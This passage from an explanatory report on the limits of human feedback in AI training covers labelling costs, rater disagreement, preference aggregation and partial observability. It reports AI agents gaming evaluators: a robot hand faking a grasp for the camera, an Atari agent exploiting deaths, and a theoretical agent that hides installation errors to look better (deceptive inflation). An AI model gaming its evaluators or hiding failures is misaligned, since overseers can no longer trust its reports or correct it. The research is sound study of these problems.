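These results support written measures, but not the kind of formula that the experts made up for Hungry Thirsty. A statistical rule needs a measurable outcome, a list of the relevant variables and a large set of similar past cases. Lenders can fit a rule to their records of who repaid, but no one can fit one that predicts which advanced AI systems are dangerous, because there is no record of thousands of such systems that includes some dangerous ones.

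### Conditions for reliable judgement

Taken together, the robot ratings, the research on expertise and the arguments about safety assessments suggest four conditions:

- **The relevant facts are visible.** The evaluator can see, or read from an instrument, whatever decides whether the behaviour is good. This was mostly true of the button and false of the patient's arm. There is a mathematical theory of what happens in training when it is false, under the name partial observability.
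- **The consequences arrive in time.** The effects of the behaviour appear before the evaluator has to give a verdict, or else follow from signs that the evaluator has learned to read. A backflip ends within seconds, while financial advice may take years to prove good or bad.
- **The judge is competent.** The evaluator has practised this particular judgement and found out when it was wrong. A job title or a feeling of confidence is not enough.
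- **Errors can be corrected later.** If a bad verdict slips through, someone will notice and can still undo the damage. In the 2018 Atari experiments, continued labelling closed loopholes that frozen reward models left open.

The first three conditions make a verdict more likely to be right, and the fourth limits the harm from a wrong one. A task doesn't have to meet all four. Maintainers who review a patch can read all the code and know the project well, but a bug may not show up for months. They can usually fix it when it does, so an occasional mistake is acceptable. A judgement that an advanced AI system is safe to release arguably meets none of the four, which is why Bowkis and colleagues look for ways to break it into parts that people can judge.

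People can reliably judge matters of their own taste. If the task is to write a story that a particular reader enjoys, that reader's verdict is correct almost by definition. But many requests to a language model involve both taste and fact. For example, a patient can judge whether an explanation of a drug is clear and friendly, but needs a pharmacist to check whether the dose is right.

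## When are human evaluators too slow?

An evaluator who can see everything relevant and knows the task well may still be too slow to train an AI system. There may be more behaviour than anyone can inspect, an action may end before the evaluator reacts, or a single piece of work may take days to judge. Reward models greatly reduce the amount of behaviour people need to inspect, but they do not shorten the time a person needs to make one difficult judgement.

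### The arithmetic of labelling

Ibarz and colleagues trained each of their Atari agents for 50 million steps. A 25-step clip lasts about 1.7 seconds, so each agent played for roughly 940 hours. Covering all of that play with pairs of clips would take a million comparisons. Contractors in the 2017 experiments typically took four seconds per comparison. At that speed, one person would need about 1,100 hours, or 28 working weeks, to train one agent on one game.

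In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found that a person overseeing the game Pong needed 0.8 seconds per observation on average. At that speed, judging each of 50 million steps would take more than five years of full-time work.

Ibarz and colleagues used at most 6,800 comparisons per agent, which would take one person under eight hours at four seconds each. The reward model scored the rest of the play by extrapolation, giving more reward to situations that resembled the clips evaluators had preferred.

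The drawback of using a reward model is that it adds its own errors to those of the evaluators. Even if it were right about 99% of steps, it would produce 500,000 wrong rewards during training. Such errors caused the endless volleys in Pong.

Human evaluation is even slower for language models, because text takes longer to judge than a video clip. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers spent thousands of hours on about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, which suggests at least two minutes each. At two minutes each, a million comparisons would take one person about 16 years of full-time work.

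### Feedback that arrives after the action

In live training, a person watches the system act and presses a button to approve or disapprove. If the system acts ten times a second and the trainer takes half a second to react, the feedback arrives five actions late. If the algorithm applies it to the latest action, a simulated car that swerves and then straightens up is penalized for straightening up. Collecting more feedback doesn't help, because the error is the same every time.

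TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, deals with this by spreading each piece of feedback over several recent actions. (Knox later led the review of reward functions for driving.) The method starts from a probability distribution $f$ for how long people take to react. If feedback arrives at time $t$, an action that began at time $a$ and ended at time $b$ gets the weight

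$$c = \int_{t-b}^{t-a} f(x)\,dx$$

Each action's weight is the probability that the person was reacting to that action. For example, if every reaction time between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely and there are ten actions a second, the two most recent actions get no weight, because nobody could have reacted to them yet. The six before them get a sixth each. A more realistic distribution peaks at the usual reaction time and has a long tail for slow responses.

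A single press of the button now gives little information about any one action. But over many presses, a bad action keeps falling within the window while the actions around it vary, so the model learns to attribute the presses to the bad action.

TAMER also avoids the problem that ruined many of the experts' rewards in Hungry Thirsty. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the agent doesn't add up predicted feedback over time. It picks the action it predicts will get the best immediate feedback, so it has no reason to stay in a mediocre state to collect more.

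The weights correct for reaction time but not for slow understanding. If the trainer takes three seconds to realise that a move was a mistake, the window in the example misses the move. Comparing recorded clips removes the reaction-time problem, since the person can answer after both clips have finished.

### Blocking an action before it happens

If even one mistake is unacceptable, someone has to judge each action before the system carries it out. Saunders and colleagues tried this with three Atari games. Whenever an agent chose a dangerous action, a person could replace it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. Two of the researchers did this for about four and a half hours per game, slowing the game down so they could keep up. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate their decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

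Nothing in an Atari game is dangerous, so the researchers treated certain events as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. They chose events that a person could prevent at the last moment without being good at the game.

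Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths continued but fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but were not blocked, never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting how bad the forbidden zone was and had to enter it again to relearn. Oversight therefore had to continue after the agent seemed to have learned to avoid it.

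Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time this takes with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong this gave 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours.

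Oversight took little human time because an untrained agent constantly tries dangerous actions. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching without a break. A safer agent therefore takes longer to oversee in this way, because the person waits longer for each example of danger. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, the researchers projected that oversight would take at least a year.

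These projections apply to one method, and Saunders and colleagues suggested ways to reduce the human labour, such as calling the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation. But *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that systems for training physical robots still generally rely on an operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It proposes a learned agent that would take over most of this work, with a person as backup.

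### Work that takes hours or days to judge

Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours to read a 100,000-word novel, and can't properly judge a summary of it until they have finished. Judging one summary for each of a thousand such novels would take more than three years of full-time work.

In 2021, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. At each level, a labeller only had to compare a summary with the short text it was based on.

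This made the judging manageable, but the results were mixed. People who had read the books gave the best model's summaries six out of seven only around 5% of the time. Human-written summaries averaged about six. Many of the model's summaries read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. A labeller at the upper levels also could not tell that a summary lower down had left out an important scene. Current language models can take in a whole book at once, so the text no longer has to be split up for them, but the people checking their summaries read no faster than they did in 2021.

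Other work is quick to read, but it takes a long time to find out whether it is good. If it takes six months to learn whether business advice worked, a developer can complete only two rounds of feedback a year, however many evaluators it hires. In practice, evaluators judge the advice by how good it seems when they read it. Some researchers try to shorten the wait by simulating the consequences.

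Slow judging doesn't necessarily stop a system from improving. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that in June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao expected a shortage of graders for training models on long proofs: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." A month later, OpenAI announced that a model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, apparently without expert feedback on every step. Three former medallists graded the final proofs, which was feasible because there were only six problems.

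Human review gets harder when systems produce long work in bulk. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 complete research papers on AI. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews in about three weeks, roughly two for each paper they covered, but 26 papers got none.

### What reviewers did when the work doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what people at a mid-sized software company do when there is too much to review. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told developers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are packages of code changes submitted for approval. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

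The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each had about twice as many to review.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

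The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Approvals without comment doubled and accounted for nearly all of the extra work. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code, but the approval doesn't show whether they did.

Careful review didn't get faster. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than about 63 hours from first change to completion. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by letting more of the work skip human review.

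It isn't clear that quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers who submitted AI-written code were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs in the following two weeks. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have, or many of the old human reviews had found little. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had generous AI budgets and did not randomly assign developers to use the tools.

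The evidence on whether AI-written code needs more review is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month and found no increase in rounds, but about 9% more comments and about 20% more time between the first human review and the final decision.

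### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each published result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. Experts usually take months or years to check major results in mathematics, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

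OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and corrected another fourteen. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error in one argument had also invalidated two papers that built on it.

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If each family has one main result, around 156 results have a machine-checked proof and 216 do not. The share was still about 42% in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). An earlier batch was much easier to trust, because in August OpenAI released Lean proofs for all ten results it announced (Quartz, 2026).

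Machine checking removes most of the human work. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that researchers led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

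Translating a proof into Lean can also be a huge job. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of an 18-page proof that became 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof cited a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated.

For the rest, mathematicians first had to decide what was worth reading. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Screening papers this way is a sensible use of limited time, but it means judging a proof by who wrote it and how it is written.

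The three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many of the other manuscripts are wrong, because experts have not checked most of them. Human authors make many mistakes too. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), an AI check of 656 mathematics papers posted online before August 2026 found major errors in about 6% of them and errors with a simple repair in another 30%. An error counted as major if a central claim needed reworking.

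### Does more time make judgements more accurate?

Saunders and colleagues' first Blocker for Road Runner worked well for 16 million frames, until the agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait there to be killed. Dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first level and score more points. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had labelled and retrained the Blocker, after which the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

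They achieved so much in 20 minutes because they looked through episodes of play for frames on which the Blocker disagreed with the human label, where a mistake was most likely. Spreading the same 20 minutes evenly across all frames would have added 0.06 seconds to each judgement.

Code review also seems to work better at a slower pace. In 2009, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed records from software engineers who had reviewed their own programs on a training course. Engineers who read no more than 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects in their code, and pace still made a difference after the researchers allowed for ability. The median pull request at the company that He and colleagues studied grew from 35 lines to 61. At 200 lines an hour, it would take 18 minutes to read instead of about 10, and each reviewer also had twice as many pull requests to read.

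More time helps evaluators only if there is more for them to find, and there was nothing more to find about the force of the robot's arm on the patient.

Even where extra time helps, it may be better to use it to collect more judgements. Suppose that people are right 75% of the time after four seconds and 90% of the time after 44. Eleven people who each take four seconds use the same total time as one person who takes 44. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of the eleven will be right about 97% of the time, which is better than the one slow judge. But suppose that a quarter of the cases mislead everyone at first glance. The majority is then right only 75% of the time, no matter how many people vote, and the slow judge does better.

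## How inconsistent are human judgements, and does it matter?

Why people disagree matters more than how often, because extra evaluators help only if they make different mistakes. Some disagreements come from mistakes, but others arise because people want different things. In those cases, a reward model can learn the wrong target no matter how many judgements it gets.

### How often evaluators agree

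Agreement figures mean little without a baseline, and two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time. In the 2020 summarisation experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, pairs of researchers agreed on the better summary 73% of the time. The labellers who ranked replies for InstructGPT agreed at about the same rate.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found less agreement on replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Four workers compared each of 500 pairs of replies and could call a pair equal. One worker's verdict matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on only one side as half a match. Random verdicts with the same share of ties would match about 55% of the time. Both replies in each pair came from the same model, so many pairs were probably close in quality.

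Experts don't do much better on work in their own field. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, had experts from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, again counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. Chance agreement would be 50% if nobody declared a tie and 56% if all three verdicts were equally common. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a person's, so evaluators may agree less as a model improves.

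Raw agreement can also look high because nearly everything gets the same verdict. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had scientists assess individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists separately assessed 908 of them and agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but they accepted most criticisms. Two people who each accepted 89% of criticisms at random would agree about 80% of the time.

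Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The chance levels below, and the corrected figures in the first three rows, are approximate calculations from the published results.

| Source | Judgement | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
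|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Which summary is better? | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Bansal and colleagues | Which reply is better? | 62.7% | 55% | 0.17 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better? | 70.8% | 50–56% | 0.34–0.42 |
| Kim and colleagues | Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 80% | 0.28 |
| Kim and colleagues | How significant is it (three levels)? | 59.9% | 42% | 0.31 |
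| Kim and colleagues | Does it have enough evidence? | 88.0% | 86% | 0.12 |

The question with the highest raw agreement has the lowest kappa. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a different correction for chance agreement, because kappa can be very low when almost every item falls into one category, even if people rarely disagree. AC1 is 0.82 for correctness and 0.86 for evidence. For training, however, it matters whether evaluators recognise the same bad outputs. If each scientist judged about 11% of criticisms incorrect, the other agreed with only a little over a third of those judgements.

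Verdicts on whole papers vary a lot too. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so a committee choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters of those papers.

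People also disagree with themselves. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman reports that experienced radiologists who judged chest X-rays as normal or abnormal contradicted themselves 20% of the time when they saw the same X-ray again. If they had judged by tossing a coin, they would have contradicted themselves 50% of the time. If a radiologist has a settled view of each X-ray but slips at random, a slip rate of only 11% is enough to produce this result, because either of the two verdicts may be the slip. Showing people the same item twice is a good way to measure random slips, since their tastes and blind spots stay the same.

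### Scoring and comparing

Most developers ask for comparisons instead of scores, partly because they expect comparisons to be more consistent. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks with 100 online workers each. In one version of each task, workers estimated a number, such as a person's age. In the other, they saw two items and chose the one with the larger number. Each worker got one version at random.

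To make the results comparable, the researchers turned each worker's scores into pairwise comparisons. For instance, if a worker guessed that two people were 30 and 40, that counted as judging the second person to be older. Five of the tasks had known answers, and random guessing on these would be wrong half the time.

| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
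|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

In the other two tasks, rating advertising taglines and search results, workers who compared items also disagreed with each other less and finished sooner.

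One common explanation is that people use scales differently, so one person's 5 is another's 7. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) adds that a person's own standards may drift over time. But the researchers only compared scores from the same worker, so a worker who was always generous would not affect the results. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by first scoring each one.

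A comparison doesn't record the size of a difference, so Shah and colleagues also pooled the answers of five workers at a time to estimate the actual values in three of the tasks. For distances, comparisons gave about half the squared error that scores did, and for piano notes they gave somewhat less error than scores. For spelling mistakes, where comparing had reduced errors only slightly, scores gave a marginally lower squared error (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks.

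The mathematics explains why neither format always wins. Suppose people give $n$ scores in total, spread evenly over $d$ items, and each score has a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error per item is then

$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{n}$$

The error from comparisons also shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, but with a different constant, so collecting more data doesn't change which format is better. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing is better when its errors are low enough relative to those of scoring, and they recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers to see how noisy each one is.

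Language model replies have no true value to check against, and ratings and pairwise comparisons may measure different things. Bansal and colleagues had one group of 13 workers rate replies from 1 to 7 and another group of 13 compare the same replies in pairs. The preferences implied by the ratings matched the comparisons for only 40.6% of the 500 pairs, when chance would give about 33%.

Most of the mismatches were mild. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. The two formats produced opposite preferences in 14% of all pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both produced a preference.

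Different people did the rating and the comparing, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. But the result was similar when one language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did both, and that can't be due to differences between people. The workers' explanations suggest that the format changes what people notice. In one case, workers comparing two replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while workers rating them separately marked the dense reply down for not following the instructions.

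The evaluation format also affected which training method seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people compared the chosen replies with those of an older OpenAI model, the ratings model's picks won 5.3 percentage points more often than unselected replies did, and the comparison model's picks won 11.2 points more often. When people rated the replies instead, the gains were about 5 points for the ratings model and 4 for the comparison model. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate their advantage over ratings.

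### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose five evaluators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right if at least three of them are:

$$10(0.7^3)(0.3^2) + 5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 \approx 0.84$$

When evaluators' errors are random slips, such as misreading a word or pressing the wrong button, the vote is right 84% of the time, and larger groups do better.

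If all five evaluators share a bias that makes them wrong about the same 30% of cases, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one evaluator alone. In practice, errors are usually partly shared and partly independent. If everyone is wrong about the same 20% of cases, and each person is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest, each is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is then right about 79% of the time, and adding more evaluators cannot raise that above 80%.

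The biased group's members also agree more often, 100% of the time compared with 58% for two independent evaluators who are each right 70% of the time. Leaving ties aside, the 70.8% agreement in GDPval could come from experts who are each right about 82% of the time and make their mistakes independently, or from experts who are right less often but make many of the same mistakes.

People may also disagree because they want different things, in which case nobody has made a mistake. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports an extreme example: three people trained to grade business school cases used different rubrics, or lists of criteria, and gave one answer scores ranging from 0% to 100%. Across the sample, two graders' scores were within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time, compared with 19% for random scores between 0 and 100. Averaging 0%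 and 100% gives 50%, a grade that may fit neither rubric.

### Pooling people who want different things

A reward model usually learns from all evaluators' comparisons together, with no input identifying who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the evaluator's income, the instructions they received or the day of the week.

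The researchers proved that ordinary training on comparisons then ranks answers by their *Borda count*, named after an 18th-century voting rule. For an answer $a$, this is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } P(a \succ b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often. On such data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer actually had. An answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the rewards rank answers by total wins.

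The answer that wins the most pairwise comparisons isn't always the one most people want. Suppose an assistant can give a short, medium or long answer to a question. Most of its users, 60%, want brevity and rank the answers short, medium, long. The other 40% want some explanation and rank them medium, long, short. If each pair is compared equally often, the medium answer wins 70% of its comparisons and the short answer wins only 60%, although most users prefer the short one.

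| Answer | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most users prefer the short answer to either alternative, but the medium answer gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to the long one. Its fitted reward is about 0.3 higher than the short answer's, which implies that 58% of users prefer medium to short, but only 40% do.

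The medium answer may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the long answer is removed from the data, the short answer beats the medium one 60% to 40%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The developer's choice of which answers to compare can therefore determine what the model learns to do.

Borda counts also give people a reason to lie. If the users who want brevity falsely claim to prefer long to medium, medium's average falls to 40% and short wins with 60%. Paid labellers may have little reason to do this, but users giving feedback on a product they rely on might do it.

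Following the majority can be harmful too. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. A minority need that information. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing it and 20% gain 20, showing it benefits users by 3.2 units on average. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to score responses higher when they leave it out.

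Scores work better than comparisons in this example. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to people's scores by least squares learns the average benefit, whereas no method can always recover it from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But using scores this way requires people to use the scale in the same way, which they often don't. Averaging scores also gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

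They found a real case of hidden context in a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. For half of the comparisons, labellers chose the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

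| Training data | Harmful reply scored above the safe one | Agreement with labellers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The labellers could have followed their instructions perfectly and still produced this result. The combined model had no information about which instructions the labellers had followed for each comparison, so it sometimes gave helpfulness more weight than harm.

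As a partial remedy, the researchers trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each reply rather than a single score. A reply that some labellers would like and others would reject gets a wide range. Ranking replies by the low end of their range therefore penalises controversial ones. In the best version, this reduced the share of harmful replies scored above safe ones to 13.4%, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness. The experiment tested reward models, not assistants trained with them. Ranking replies this way would also penalise the Pell Grant information, because users disagree about it.

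### When more labels are enough

Random slips mostly just cost money. Suppose that careful evaluators slightly prefer one answer, and each verdict has a probability $e$ of flipping by accident. The flips shrink the majority's margin by a factor of $1-2e$, so the number of comparisons needed to detect it grows by roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

The radiologists' estimated slip rate of 11% requires about 1.6 times as many comparisons. A rate of 30% requires about six times as many, and a rate of 45% requires a hundred times as many.

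Even random errors can distort a ranking, however, if people judge some answers less consistently than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, training ranks answers correctly by average value when the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. They also tested a case where the distribution varies. Each option is a number from 0 to 1, which is also its average value, but people judge any option above 0.8 to be worth twice its value half the time and nothing the other half. The option at 1 therefore wins only about 55% of its comparisons, while the option at 0.79 wins about 89% and gets a higher reward, although it is worth less.

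More labels can average out random disagreement between judges, but they can't correct a shared bias or settle whose wishes a reward model should follow. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared the work of AI agents with and without added skills. Two experts' quality ratings of the same work differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point gap between the two kinds of agent. If the experts' differences were random and the work itself varied little in quality, roughly 40 ratings for each kind of agent would be enough to detect a gap of that size reliably. If one expert cared about statistical rigour and the other about readability, more ratings would only give a more precise average of their two standards.

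Developers can check which problem they have before paying for more labels. Showing the same evaluator an item more than once reveals random slips, and items with known answers can reveal shared bias. To find real differences in what people want, developers need to record who made each judgement and what instructions they had, then check whether disagreements are linked to the evaluator or the instructions.

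## When are human evaluators misled?

Measures of consistency won't reveal a mistake that all the evaluators share. They may all be wrong because they can't see a fact that would correct them, or because the behaviour looks better than it is even when they can see everything they need. Training can then favour behaviour that misleads evaluators, even though nobody intended that.

### The hand in front of the camera

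In an early case described in OpenAI's 2017 post on learning from human preferences, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

The hand learned to hover where it appeared to be grasping, without needing any concept of a camera or an evaluator. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same on video, evaluators give them the same reward. Hovering in the right place is much easier to learn than grasping, so trial and error will tend to find it first, and switching to a real grasp would earn no extra reward.

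The fix also depended on someone noticing that the hand was empty. Better camera work can reveal depth, but it can't show things like how hard a robot's hand presses on a patient's arm.

### Looking good and being good

*Partial observability* means that the evaluator sees only part of what a system did or caused. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training on human comparisons favours under this condition. Let $G$ be the true total reward for what the system did. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened from the part they see. Let $G_{\text{obs}}$ be the total reward they expect given that belief. If evaluators compare behaviours by $G_{\text{obs}}$, a reward model trained on their comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

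The evaluator can err in either direction:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is how much they overestimate the behaviour, and $E^-$ is how much they underestimate it. Write $\overline{E}^+$ and $\overline{E}^-$ for the averages of these errors over everything a policy does, $J$ for the policy's average true reward, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average reward as the evaluator sees it. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the one that is truly best:

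- **Deceptive inflation.** The policy looks better than the best policy (higher $J_{\text{obs}}$), and evaluators overestimate it more (higher $\overline{E}^+$).
- **Overjustification.** The policy is worse than the best policy (lower $J$), and evaluators underestimate it less (lower $\overline{E}^-$). It gives up real value to make its good work visible.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. Going through the work in detail for the full hour would leave the adviser better informed, but it would be a poor use of the meeting.

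Their theorem concerns the policy that training would produce with unlimited comparisons, and assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. If this policy is not truly the best one, and the truly best policy does not look best to the evaluator, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The reasoning is short. For any behaviour, $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$, so for any policy

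$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^-$$

The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so the gap between its apparent and actual performance is larger. That gap equals the evaluators' overestimation minus their underestimation, so they must overestimate the trained policy more than the best policy, or underestimate it less.

### Installing software unseen

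Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. In one example, the agent can skip a package called CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. The following numbers are invented. Half of all installation attempts fail. A successful installation is worth 10, skipping the package 0, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because hidden errors make the failure harder to repair.

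If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they value such a log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward as judged |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs and shows errors | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 4.7 |

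Training selects the agent that hides its errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation. An agent that shows its errors would receive more reward only if the evaluator suspected a hidden failure behind more than two thirds of silent logs.

Being more suspicious doesn't always help. In the other example, the package is NumPy, and a *successful* installation leaves no message. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but the user would rather not read it. Suppose that a quiet success is worth 10, a success with a long log is worth 8, and a failure always shows an error and is worth −4. As before, half of the attempts fail.

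| What the agent does | True average reward | Judged by a suspicious evaluator | Judged by a trusting evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Installs quietly | 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with a long log | 2 | 2 | 2 |

One evaluator is suspicious and thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of meaning that an installation succeeded, while a more trusting evaluator puts the chance at 50%. Training on the suspicious evaluator's judgments produces an agent that pads its logs, and training on the trusting evaluator's judgments produces one that does nothing. No level of trust makes a quiet installation score highest, because an agent that skips the work also leaves a silent log and never shows an error.

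The mistake in these examples comes from the evaluator's beliefs about the agent. Lang and colleagues point out that an evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would judge it correctly on average. Someone who knew that the agent always tried to install CUDA and hid errors would read a silent log as a failure. Real evaluators don't know the policy this well, and it changes while they are judging it.

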